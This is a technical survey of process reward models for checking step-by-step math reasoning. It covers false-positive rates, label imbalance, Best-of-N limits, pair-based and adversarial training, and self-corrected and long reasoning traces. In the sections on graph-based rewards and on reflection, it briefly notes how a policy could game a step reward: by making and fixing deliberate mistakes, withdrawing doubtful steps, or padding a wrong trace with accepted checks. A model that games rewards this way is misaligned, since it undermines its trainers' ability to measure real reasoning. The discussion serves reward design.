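The Qwen PRM does better on mistakes that policies make on their own than on the errors planted in PRMBench. On ProcessBench, it locates the first error in 71% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and about 55% of the flawed olympiad-level ones. The two benchmarks measure different things, but PRMBench probably overstates how often this PRM would miss an ordinary mistake. Careful readers can find most of the planted errors. Three volunteers scored 83.8 on PRMBench's combined measure, compared with 65.5 for the Qwen PRM and 68.8 for the best models tested.

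### Does label imbalance explain it?

In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps but only 14.2% of the whole solutions are labelled correct. This is possible because a wrong solution usually adds only one negative label, at the end of a run of positive ones (1, 1, …, 1, 0), as *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) describes. Suppose that 14 of 100 ten-step solutions are right and the other 86 go wrong at step five, where their labels end. There are then 484 positive labels and 86 negative ones, so 85% of the labelled steps are correct.

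*Athena* (2025) counts the PRM800K labels as 76% good, 12% neutral and 12% bad, or about six good labels for every bad one. The usual loss treats each step as a separate classification, so a model that fits the data well also learns this base rate:

odds that a step is correct = [P(step | correct) / P(step | wrong)] × (share correct / share wrong).

Suppose a step should score 0.25 when correct and wrong steps are equally common. When there are 76 correct steps for every 12 wrong ones, the same step scores 0.68, and the model accepts it.

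However, the base rate multiplies the odds of every step by the same factor, so it doesn't change the order of the scores. Best-of-N with the minimum or the last step's score would pick the same solution either way. In theory, imbalance shifts the cut-off without affecting how well the scores separate right steps from wrong ones. In practice it could also hurt the separation, since a model trained on few wrong steps has less to learn them from.

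Several results suggest that imbalance isn't the main cause. General models not trained as PRMs are often lenient toward wrong steps too. When Song and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-Math-72B to judge steps, it accepted 96.9% of the correct ones but rejected only 15.9% of the wrong ones. Llemma-PRM800k-7B, named after the skewed PRM800K dataset, had a much smaller gap, accepting 66.4% of correct steps and rejecting 48.5% of wrong ones. This comparison is loose because each model used its own cut-off. The Qwen PRM's developers trained it on their own filtered labels, so the skew in PRM800K can't be the direct cause of its leniency, though their data may well be skewed too.

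The most direct evidence comes from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* itself, which fine-tuned the Qwen PRM with the ordinary loss on pairs of one correct and one wrong step to remove the imbalance. The false-positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. A short round of fine-tuning may not be enough to undo the original training, but a larger set of 132,000 pairs lowered the rate only to 67.0%. *Athena* tried giving more weight to training samples with errors in a PRM for problems that include images. Doubling the weight raised Best-of-8 accuracy from 74.8% to 75.2%, and a tenfold weight gave 74.9%.

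Imbalance also can't easily explain why the same PRM rejects 60.5% of confident falsehoods and 18.1% of steps with a missing premise. Detecting a missing premise requires working out what the argument needed, while a false statement may contradict something the model has already learned. Imbalance probably makes PRMs more lenient, as would Monte Carlo labels that mark some wrong steps as right, but most of the misses seem to happen because the errors are hard to detect. To separate the effects of imbalance and difficulty, one could train the same base model several times on the same wrong steps, vary the number of correct ones, and compare the results at every cut-off.

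### How false positives limit Best-of-N

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* also derives a limit on what Best-of-N can achieve. Suppose the reward model answers only yes or no, the N solutions are independent samples, and Best-of-N picks at random among the accepted ones. A share p of the policy's solutions is correct. The reward model accepts all of these and a share a of the wrong ones. Of all samples, p are then correct and accepted, and (1 − p)a are wrong and accepted, so the chance that an accepted solution is correct is

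p / (p + (1 − p)a).

As N grows, the chance that the model accepts nothing goes to zero, and accuracy approaches this ceiling. With p = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.38 at a = 0.693 and 0.48 at a = 0.471. These values of a are the Qwen PRM's false-positive rates on PRMBench before and after the retraining described below. They are only illustrative, because they are rates for single steps and the theorem uses the rate for whole solutions. At a = 0.693, the model accepts so many solutions that three samples are enough to bring accuracy within half a percentage point of the ceiling.

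The rate for whole solutions could be much lower. Suppose a solution passes only if every step passes, the PRM's errors on different steps are independent, and all solutions are equally long. Then (0.693/0.954)^k replaces a for solutions with k wrong steps, and the ceiling is 0.37 with one wrong step, 0.45 with two and 0.61 with four. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a PRM that misses a misconception once will probably miss it again when a later step repeats it.

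The paper concludes that false negatives only slow Best-of-N down, but it proves this only for a = 0. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general ceiling, pT/(pT + (1 − p)F), where T is the share of correct solutions accepted and F is the share of wrong ones accepted. When F is above zero, rejecting correct solutions also lowers the ceiling. The retrained PRM accepts 87.3% of correct steps, down from 95.4%. Accounting for this changes the two ceilings to 0.37 and 0.44 and removes about a quarter of the improvement.

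Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same checker can make results worse. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, 60% of the wrong answers are plausible enough that the checker accepts them on three calls in four. It accepts the rest on one call in twenty. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a vote over very many calls accepts all the plausible ones, which make up 60%. This lowers the ceiling on accuracy from 0.56 to 0.50.

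The ceiling is lowest on hard problems. With a = 0.693, it is 0.07 when p is 0.05. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found a higher share of false positives on problems that had needed more attempts.

The most important assumption is that the verifier gives only yes-or-no verdicts. Real PRMs give graded scores, and Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest one, so with many samples the outcome depends on which solutions get the very top scores. Accuracy approaches 1 if those solutions are all correct, even when the model accepts 69% of wrong solutions at its usual cut-off, and approaches 0 if they are wrong. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) therefore analyses how a verifier's errors combine with the policy's coverage of good solutions, without reducing the verifier to one false-positive rate.

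PRMBench results are a poor guide to how well a PRM selects solutions. Song and colleagues ran Best-of-8 with 13 PRMs on four benchmarks, and every PRM averaged between 82.6% and 84.4%. ReasonEval-7B, which rejects only 21.2% of wrong steps, reached 82.9%. Math-Shepherd, which rejects 61.1% of wrong steps but also almost half of the correct ones, reached 83.8%.

### Training on pairs of steps

PRISM, the repair proposed in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trains a PRM to rank two possible next steps after the same partial solution. If the correct step scores r⁺ and the wrong one r⁻, the loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ is the logistic function. Suppose r⁺ is 0.85 and r⁻ is 0.80. The ordinary loss pushes the 0.80 hard towards zero even though the order is already right, while the pair loss only widens the gap. An earlier method, PQM, cited in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling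 via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), also trains on rankings, but most PRMs still classify each step separately.

PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs of correct and wrong next steps. The researchers raised the total to about 220,000 by using later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. In a quadratic equation, for example, the final root may be correct, but it doesn't follow until the equation has been simplified. Training starts with pairs that the PRM already separates widely and moves on to closer ones. The researchers drop every pair in which the wrong step scores higher than the correct one because they consider these too hard to learn from reliably, which removes the clearest examples of plausible wrong steps with high scores.

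| Further training of the Qwen PRM | Wrong steps accepted (%) | Correct steps accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 95.4 |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Pair loss, 12,000 pairs, easy to hard | 60.6 | 92.8 |
| PRISM: pair loss, 132,000 pairs, easy to hard | 47.1 | 87.3 |

Much of the drop in the false-positive rate from 69.3% to 47.1% may come from lower scores overall, which have the same effect as a higher cut-off. The pair loss doesn't fix the general level of the scores, since adding 0.1 to both steps' scores leaves the loss unchanged. All the scores can therefore drift down, which lowers the false-positive rate at a fixed cut-off. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, raising the original PRM's cut-off until it accepted 87.3% of correct steps would lower its false-positive rate to about 49% without retraining. The researchers plot both error rates across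 many cut-offs and report a better trade-off for PRISM, so some of the gain is probably real.

On PRMBench's combined measure, the PRM's score rose from 55.0 to 66.0 on circular reasoning and from 57.7 to 62.4 on missing premises, but its average over contradictions, wrong domains, false statements and confident falsehoods stayed at 71.0. This fits the training data. Most of the added pairs train the PRM to recognize steps that come too early, and circular reasoning also uses a result before deriving it. The pairs do little to train it to spot false statements.

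On ProcessBench, PRISM makes the PRM stricter but not better overall. On the MATH part, it raises the share of errors the PRM locates from 67.0% to 72.6%, but lowers the share of error-free solutions it accepts from 91.1% to 82.0%. (The paper's column labels appear to be swapped, so these figures follow its text.) Average F1 across the four parts falls from 73.0 to 72.3.

The paper reports gains of up to 33% in Best-of-N and 22% in guided search, and better policies after training on PRISM's scores. Its Best-of-N experiments don't test the theorem, because they add up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and choose the answer with the highest total. This rule favors answers that the policy gives often, even if none of the solutions with that answer has the highest individual score. The MATH500 experiments also used only 100 problems.

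### Training against a model that writes errors

A PRM trained on a fixed set of wrong steps can learn only about the errors in that set. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) instead train a second model, the generator, to write errors that the PRM misses. In their method, APRM, both models start from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution. It earns 1 point if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM earns 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. The two models take turns training. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps, which also removes the label imbalance.

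The generator's errors became subtler during training. One problem involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, depending on whether that roll was odd or even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it correctly found that the chance of then rolling a 2 is 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it weighted the two equally and got 1/4. The right answer is 2/9, because the first roll has only a one-in-three chance of being odd.

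A program decides whether each rewritten step is wrong by comparing it with the reference step. It checks whether the two are algebraically or numerically equal and looks for problems such as division by zero or inconsistent units. This requires no human labels, but the program might count a valid step as an error if it takes a different route from the reference, and the PRM would then learn to reject it.

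Juneja and colleagues tested APRM by having it guide four larger models on five mathematics benchmarks. The clearest gains were on OlympiadBench. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, accuracy was 89.4% with APRM, 84.3% with a PRM trained on labels from tree search, and 79.2% with a baseline trained on hard wrong steps. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, APRM was no better than the tree-search PRM with any of the four models. The paper reports an average gain of 3.4 points over the tree-search PRM, but some of its printed averages don't match the individual scores, which give an average gain of 2.3 points.

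These results suggest that errors aimed at a PRM's current weaknesses are more useful than a fixed set of hard errors. Juneja and colleagues didn't test how much APRM lowers the false-positive rate on PRMBench, so we can't compare it directly with PRISM.

The trained PRM still misses some errors, especially when a solution uses a theorem without checking that its conditions hold. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose signs change in blocks instead of at every term. It also accepted a use of Jensen's inequality for a function that is concave on only part of the relevant range. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator is too small to write many errors of this kind, which would have left the PRM few examples to learn from.

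## What happens when the reasoning backtracks and corrects itself?

A policy sometimes makes a mistake, notices it a few lines later and still reaches the right answer. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how three open PRMs handle this. Every solution reached the right answer, but some had no errors and others had an error that the policy corrected. The table shows the percentage that each PRM judged correct.

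| PRM | Error-free solutions | Self-corrected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 98 | 88 |
| Skywork 7B | 93 | 59 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79 | 27 |

The Qwen PRM looks best by far, but it may have accepted some of the self-corrected solutions because it missed the error. In a separate test on labelled steps, more than a third of the steps it accepted were wrong. Only 6% of the steps that the Skywork PRM accepted were wrong, but it rejected about two thirds of the correct steps.

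### How long traces differ from the training data

A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 first writes out its working at length, then gives a short, tidy response. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, point out that the working branches and returns to earlier steps, and that its steps are less coherent than those in the response. In one of their examples, a model estimates the error in the combined capacitance of two capacitors. Its working includes a remark that the first formula it considered was wrong, then gives an error of 4.33 picofarads, raises the possibility of a cleaner method, and gives 6. A PRM scoring this working has to determine whether the second figure contradicts the first or replaces it.

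The traces are also much longer than the solutions most PRMs learned from. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained averaged 2,339 tokens per GSM8K problem and 12,908 per problem from AIME 2024, a hard school competition. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), most open PRMs accept only short inputs, for example 4,000 tokens, while reasoning models can write 32,000.

It is also unclear what counts as a step. Splitting at blank lines produces many fragments, so Yang and colleagues had a language model regroup the text into larger units, which average about 500 tokens on AIME. In another experiment, they split the same AIME traces in two ways, at blank lines and at words that signal reflection. The choice of method changed the number of problems solved by at most one out of 30 for each of four PRMs, although the PRMs may have picked different traces with the same answer.

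The most basic mismatch is in the labels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, write the usual PRM loss for one solution as

(1/T′) Σ ℓ(f(x₁:ₜ), zₜ), summed from t = 1 to T′,

where f(x₁:ₜ) is the score after step t, zₜ is that step's label, ℓ is the classification loss and T′ is the position of the first wrong step (or the last step, if none is wrong). Nothing after T′ enters the loss. The PRM therefore gets no training on what follows an error, and its scores there are an extrapolation.

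Some methods go further and assume that a solution never recovers from an error. Jia and colleagues label a partial solution as wrong if it contains an error anywhere, so adding more steps can't make it right. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents a PRM whose score drops at the first error and stays low, and describes this as a strength. The later steps in its examples are wrong, so the low scores are correct, but the same behaviour would be a fault on a trace that corrects itself.

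Monte Carlo labels can credit a wrong step when the model completing the solution repairs the error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* proposes having a language model read each successful completion and check whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being labelled. Completions that succeed because of such a correction no longer count in the step's favour.

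The labels also depend more on the completing model as solutions get longer. When Yang and colleagues labelled 1,000 solutions with two different completing models, the labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as the number of steps rose.

### One mistake and its correction

Suppose a garden is 8 metres long and 5 metres wide, and fencing costs $3 per metre. A policy works out the cost of fencing all the way round:

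1. The cost is the perimeter times $3.
2. The perimeter is 8 + 5 = 13 metres.
3. The fence costs 13 × 3 = $39.
4. Wait, that counts only two of the four sides. The perimeter is 2 × 13 = 26 metres.
5. The fence costs 26 × 3 = $78.
6. The answer is $78.

The table gives invented scores from three kinds of PRM for a solution in which step 2 is wrong, step 3 builds on the error, and step 4 corrects it. The first kind gives a low score to everything after an error, the second scores each step on whether it is sound given any corrections, and the third estimates the chance of a right answer. The last column is for a rival solution with a wrong answer, whose mistake none of the PRMs detects.

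| | Low after any error | Judges each step | Forecasts success | Wrong rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores | 0.95, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.10, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.60, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.80 for all six |
| Last step | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Product | below 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Mean | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

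Under the minimum rule, the incorrect rival trace beats the corrected one with all three PRMs. The PRM that judges each step scores the steps accurately, but the corrected trace wins only under the last-step rule. With the PRM whose scores never recover after the error, the corrected trace loses under every rule.

This may be why Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the four rules. Their PRMs were trained on labels that stop at the first error, so changing the rule afterwards couldn't add the information missing from the scores.

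### Does training on recoveries help?

Yang and colleagues tried to fix the labels by having a reasoning model judge every step under two rules. A step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, even if its own arithmetic is right, and a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is correct. In the fence example, step 3 is therefore wrong and steps 4 to 6 are correct. These rules suit the last-step score, which they used for Best-of-N, because an uncorrected error makes the last step wrong too.

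The labels depend heavily on which model is the judge. When people checked both each model's verdicts and its reasons, OpenAI's o1 was right 96% of the time and GPT-4o 67%.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM was trained on 1.7 million samples. In Best-of-64 selection, it chose a correct answer for 81.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other PRMs. Its lead over the average of the others grew from 0.4 points on GSM8K to 6.0 on MATH500 and 8.0 on AIME 2024. The traces got longer across these benchmarks, but the problems also got harder, so trace length may not explain the growing lead. The 8-point lead on AIME also amounts to only two or three problems.

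A more direct test trained the PRM with and without the steps after the first error:

| Training labels | MATH500, Best-of-64 (%) | AIME 2024, solved out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 79.2 | 7 |
| Up to the first error, same traces | 78.0 | 6 |
| Up to the first error, more traces to match the number of labels | 79.2 | 5 |

On MATH500, adding more traces fully made up for the missing steps. On AIME, the full labels did better by one or two problems, which could easily be chance. The missing recoveries are a real gap in the data, but this experiment gives little reason to think they are the main limit on how well PRMs choose between long traces. Having plenty of labelled steps from long traces may matter at least as much.

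Lee and colleagues offer evidence that seems stronger. They tested reward models on ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRMs were much worse than the ORMs at accepting these solutions. Moving from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had better learned the assumption that reasoning can't recover from a wrong step.

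However, these solutions make up 15.3% of the 3,400 in ProcessBench, or about 520, and are almost certainly the same 521 that Zhang and colleagues used to test whether PRMs catch faulty reasoning behind a right answer. In that test a PRM should flag the error, but here it should accept the solution. An ORM that accepts every right answer does well here but would catch none of the errors in that test. Presumably some of the solutions correct their error, while others reach the right answer by luck, as when cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4. Until someone separates the two groups, we can't tell whether a reward model with a low acceptance rate is wrongly rejecting corrected solutions or rightly rejecting lucky ones.

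Lee and colleagues also argue that PRM errors build up with length. Under the product rule, for example, the logarithm of a solution's score is the sum of the logarithms of its T step scores. If each of these logarithms has an independent error with variance σ², the sum's error has variance Tσ². An ORM makes only one judgement, so its error needn't grow with length. They prove a version that allows some correlation between the step errors.

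Their measurements partly agree. On questions from 14 subjects, PRMs got worse at judging solutions, relative to ORMs, as the number of steps increased. But across the subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain over majority voting was −0.06 for a discriminative PRM and 0.32 for a discriminative ORM. With 14 subjects, neither is distinguishable from zero. Most of the solutions were short by current standards, and seven of the eight length groups contained solutions of 13 steps or fewer.

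### ReasonFlux-PRM

Zou and colleagues ran two tests of existing PRMs on long traces before building their own. In one, they used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B to score traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking on the same 1,000 problems, splitting each trace at blank lines and averaging the step scores. R1's traces scored somewhat higher on average, but the two sets of scores overlapped heavily. They overlapped less when the PRM scored only the final responses.

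They conclude that the PRM has trouble telling good traces from bad ones. But overlapping scores are a failure only if one model's traces really are better, and the comparison doesn't measure that independently. The clearer separation on final responses could also come from differences in the models' writing styles. A more informative test would take pairs of traces for the same problem, one sound and one flawed, and count how often the PRM scores the sound one higher.

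In the other test, Zou and colleagues used each PRM to select training data. The PRM scored 59,000 Gemini traces, and they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 1,000 with the highest scores. The table shows each fine-tuned model's accuracy, in percent, on two sets of maths problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Who or what chose the 1,000 traces | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
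|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 13.3 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Skywork 7B | 13.3 | 71.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 26.7 | 73.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | 33.3 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| The same PRM, reading only final responses | 36.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| People | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM 7B | 40.0 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

Zou and colleagues write that PRM-selected data can harm later training. That is mostly true compared with human-selected data, but compared with random data, only the Math-Shepherd PRM's selections were consistently worse. The 72B Qwen PRM's selections were much better than random, so its scores for long traces evidently contain useful information. Selecting data by its scores for the final responses alone gained one problem on AIME, four on MATH500 and three on GPQA-Diamond, which is weak evidence for the claim that the format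 of the traces makes its scores less reliable.

Their own PRM learns from 10,000 traces with two kinds of target. The target for a step combines three quantities:

- its similarity to the corresponding step of the final response, measured with text embeddings;
- GPT-4o's rating of its logic;
- its coherence with the step before, also measured with embeddings.

To set the target for a whole trace, GPT-4o extracts the trace's general strategy, and another model tries to solve the problem several times by following it. The target is the share of those attempts that are correct. A mistake that the policy later fixed doesn't affect this target, as long as the strategy works.

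The step target is less convincing. Two of its three parts measure whether a step is on topic, and the formula gives the most weight to whichever part scores highest. If a step gets 0.9 for similarity, 0.1 for logic and 0.5 for coherence, the weights are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32, and the target is 0.60, even though GPT-4o rated the logic as unsound. A sensible approach that the policy later abandoned may also look unlike anything in the final response. GPT-4o's rating is meant to protect such steps, but it gets little weight when it is the lowest of the three.

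ReasonFlux-PRM still performs well. Training on the data it selected led to 39 more correct answers on MATH500 than training on the data selected by the 72B Qwen PRM. In reinforcement learning, adding its score to a plain answer check raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy's MATH500 accuracy from 73.6% to 77.2%. Adding the 7B Qwen PRM's score instead raised it to 74.8%.

The headline row seems to mix results from two settings of α, the weight on the whole-trace score, so it slightly overstates performance. The AIME figure of 40.0% matches α = 0.8, while the MATH500 figure matches α = 1.0, which gave only 33.3% on AIME. Lowering α to 0.1 cut the MATH500 figure to 81.2%, so the whole-trace score contributes to the gains. None of these experiments directly tests whether the PRM scores corrections properly.

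### Reasoning as a graph that the policy can revise

Jia and colleagues suggest a neater solution but haven't tested it. They treat the reasoning as a graph whose nodes are premises and conclusions, with an arrow from each node to whatever follows from it. When the policy backtracks, it deletes or changes nodes. The PRM scores only the reasoning that remains, rewritten as an ordinary solution without backtracking.

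After step 3 of the fence example, the graph contains a perimeter of 13 metres and a cost of $39. Step 4 replaces the 13 with 26 and removes the $39. The graph then contains a short, correct solution, which even a PRM that was never trained on corrections could score. A step improves the reasoning if it lowers f, the estimated probability that the graph contains an error, and worsens it if it raises f.

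This also suggests a safe way to reward corrections. If each step's reward is the fall in f, the rewards add up to the starting value of f minus the final value. A policy that deliberately makes a mistake and then fixes it loses as much reward at the mistake as it gains at the correction. If the scheme rewarded only improvements, the policy could earn extra reward by making mistakes and fixing them.

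Building the graph is the difficult part. Policies often abandon a line of reasoning without marking the change, or question a result in the text and then keep it, so a language model would have to judge which steps are still in use. If it mistakenly deleted an error that the policy had not withdrawn, the PRM would be scoring a better solution than the policy wrote. An empty graph also contains no errors, so a policy could lower f by withdrawing every doubtful step, and the reward would need a separate term for progress.

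### Finding errors in long traces

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models. The traces average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped the steps into sections, about 16 per trace, and people with graduate degrees marked the sections that were wrong. A model being tested has to find every wrong section, not only the first.

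| PRM | F1 | Lowest-scoring section is wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 29.2 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 72B | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B PRM (DeepSeek data) | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 3.1 | 31.9 |
| Skywork 7B | 2.2 | 31.6 |

All the F1 scores are low, but the cut-off makes some PRMs look worse than they are. A section counts as flagged if its score is more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average over the whole dataset. If half of a PRM's scores were 0 and half were 1, the average and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, so the cut-off would be 0 and no section could fall below it. Something like this probably happened to the Skywork PRMs. The section they score lowest is wrong far more often than the one the Llama PRM scores lowest, although their F1 is much lower.

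The best general model, GPT-4 Turbo, did better, with an F1 of 40.8, but o1-mini scored only 19.9, compared with 87.9 on ProcessBench. The two tests use different measures, and He and colleagues chose traces that were likely to contain errors, but a good score on short solutions clearly didn't guarantee a good score here. These general models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

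The general models' F1 was markedly lower on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on traces of 1,000 to 3,000, while the PRMs' F1 stayed fairly steady, though at a lower level. He et al. attribute this steadiness to the PRMs scoring one section at a time.

They report how low the first wrong section ranks among a trace's scores, but not whether PRMs find early errors more easily than late ones. This matters because an error's position affects what the score should be. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* found that reasoning models are especially vulnerable to errors in their first steps, so a PRM that forecasts success should give a low score after an early error, even if recovery is possible in principle.

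### Does reflection deserve reward?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *First Try Matters* that reflection usually doesn't fix mistakes, which weakens the case for a reward model that favours traces containing a lot of it. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, and had a language model mark every place where a trace reached a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

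More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. In DeltaBench, people judged about two thirds of reflections useless.

These figures understate the value of checking in two ways. Only a wrong answer can be corrected, so if a policy's first answer is right 80% of the time, a gain of 2 points means reflection corrected a tenth of the wrong answers. The definition also leaves out corrections made before the first answer. If the policy in the fence example had corrected for the missing sides at step 3, before calculating a cost, Kang and colleagues would not have counted the correction.

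The small gain from reflection is still worth something. In an attempt to save tokens, stopping the reasoning once a trace had produced a few plausible answers cut token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points, about as much as reflection adds.

Reflection may also be useful in training data because it improves a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on correct traces. They cut the traces after the first, second and so on up to the sixth possible answer, and kept the total number of tokens the same. The models trained on the longest traces were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and better correction for only 0.3. So a trace with many checks can be good training data even when none of the checks changed anything.

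None of this justifies rewarding reflection for its own sake, though some scoring rules already do so by accident. In the fence example, the PRM that judges each step gives the corrected trace a mean score of 0.66, below the wrong trace's 0.80. If the policy added six more checks of the same answer, each scoring 0.95, the mean would rise to 0.804 and the corrected trace would win. That would be the right result, but a wrong trace could be padded in the same way if the PRM accepted its checks. The minimum rule has the opposite fault. Correcting an error doesn't raise a trace's score, so training on that score gives the policy little incentive to correct its errors.

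*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) instead proposes rewarding reflections for their quality. A reflection must first be truthful, which means it must not invent errors in correct steps or approve wrong ones. Only a truthful reflection can earn more for proposing a fix, locating the error precisely, checking rigorously or getting the reasoning out of a loop. Step 4 of the fence example would score well, while a sixth repetition of the same check would earn little beyond the credit for being truthful. But a reward model can't judge whether a reflection is truthful without judging whether the earlier step was right, and PRMs did badly at that on DeltaBench.

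## Do reward models that reason before scoring do better?

A discriminative PRM scores a step in a single pass through the network. A generative verifier can first redo the arithmetic or try a counterexample, so it should catch more errors. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested this by training two 7-billion-parameter PRMs on the same 23,000 examples. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step, the PRM that wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict had an F1 of 75.2, compared with 60.0 for the one that gave its verdict immediately.

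### How GenPRM judges a step

Take the wrong step in the fence example, which gives the perimeter of an 8-by-5-metre garden as 13 metres. GenPRM reads the question, the solution up to that step and everything it has already written about the earlier steps. It then writes an analysis, which might point out that a rectangle has two sides of each length. Next it writes a short Python program to check the claim. A computer runs the program and adds the output, 26, to the text. Finally, GenPRM writes "Yes" or "No", and the step's score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

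r = P(Yes | question, steps so far, analyses and program outputs so far).

GenPRM can also score a step several times and average the results. If three runs give 0.9 and five give 0.1, the average is 0.4, which is below the 0.5 cut-off, so the step counts as wrong.

Zhao and colleagues made the training data by sampling solutions to 7,500 competition problems. They used Monte Carlo sampling, with 32 to 128 completions, to estimate the chance of success before and after each step. A step counted as correct if the chance after it was at least 0.8 times the chance before it. A step that cuts the chance from 0.5 to 0.3 counts as wrong, although its hard Monte Carlo label would usually be "correct". On a hard problem, a step that lowers the chance from 0.10 to 0.09 counts as correct, although its soft label would be only 0.09.

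A larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, then wrote an analysis and a program for every step. The researchers discarded any solution where a language model's verdicts differed from their labels, which removed about half. They then fine-tuned GenPRM to imitate the rest. *ScalePRM* doesn't need known answers. In one version, a model checks each solution 16 times and the most common verdict is used for the labels, so a mistake shared by most of the checks ends up in the training data.

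Relative labels with a cut-off of 0.8 gave GenPRM an F1 of 75.2, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. A cut-off of 1.0 lowered the F1 to 72.3. The researchers compared cut-offs on ProcessBench itself, so some of the gain may be luck. The written analysis matters much more than the choice of labels. The table compares PRMs trained to write different things before the verdict, with eight runs per step.

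| What the PRM writes first | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| A program, without running it | 64.2 |
| A program, with its output | 69.6 |
| An analysis in words | 78.8 |
| An analysis, a program and its output | 80.5 |

These figures probably overstate the benefit of reasoning itself. GenPRM learned from full analyses written by QwQ-32B, which scores 83.7 on ProcessBench, while the PRM that writes nothing learned from one word per step. The discriminative Qwen PRM of the same size had about 15 times as many training examples and reached 73.5, almost as high as a single run of GenPRM. So writing an analysis may mainly be a way to learn from fewer labelled solutions. Averaging eight runs gives GenPRM a clear lead but uses a lot of tokens. On one set of contest problems, sampling more solutions and taking the most common answer worked better than using GenPRM when the token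 budget was small. GenPRM did better only with a larger budget.

Reasoning before scoring seems to help most on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues report in *GPRM* that GenPRM locates 68% of the errors in OlympiadBench solutions but only 61% of those in GSM8K solutions. The Qwen PRM, by contrast, locates a larger share of the errors on GSM8K than on olympiad-level problems. However, GenPRM also wrongly rejects about a quarter of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions.

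The input a verifier gets can matter as much as the reasoning it writes. When Zhang and colleagues let their generative PRM read the steps after the one it was judging, the share of cases where it placed the first error at the wrong step fell from 37.6% to 15.7%. They say this is largely because some detours look like mistakes until a later step uses them. In guided search, the later steps don't exist yet, so the policy has to finish every candidate before this PRM can score it.

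### Switching the reasoning on and off

In early 2025, the main evidence for reasoning before scoring was that o1-mini scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, while the best 7B PRM scored 73.5. But those two models differ in far more than whether they reason first. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by running the same general models with long reasoning on and off. It tested them on ProcessBench and on its own benchmark, also called LSR-Ben, which has 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. The table shows F1 for finding the first error.

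| Model | ProcessBench, off | ProcessBench, on | LSR-Ben, off | LSR-Ben, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.1 | 73.6 | 29.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.3 | 75.7 | 34.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.9 | 76.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 |
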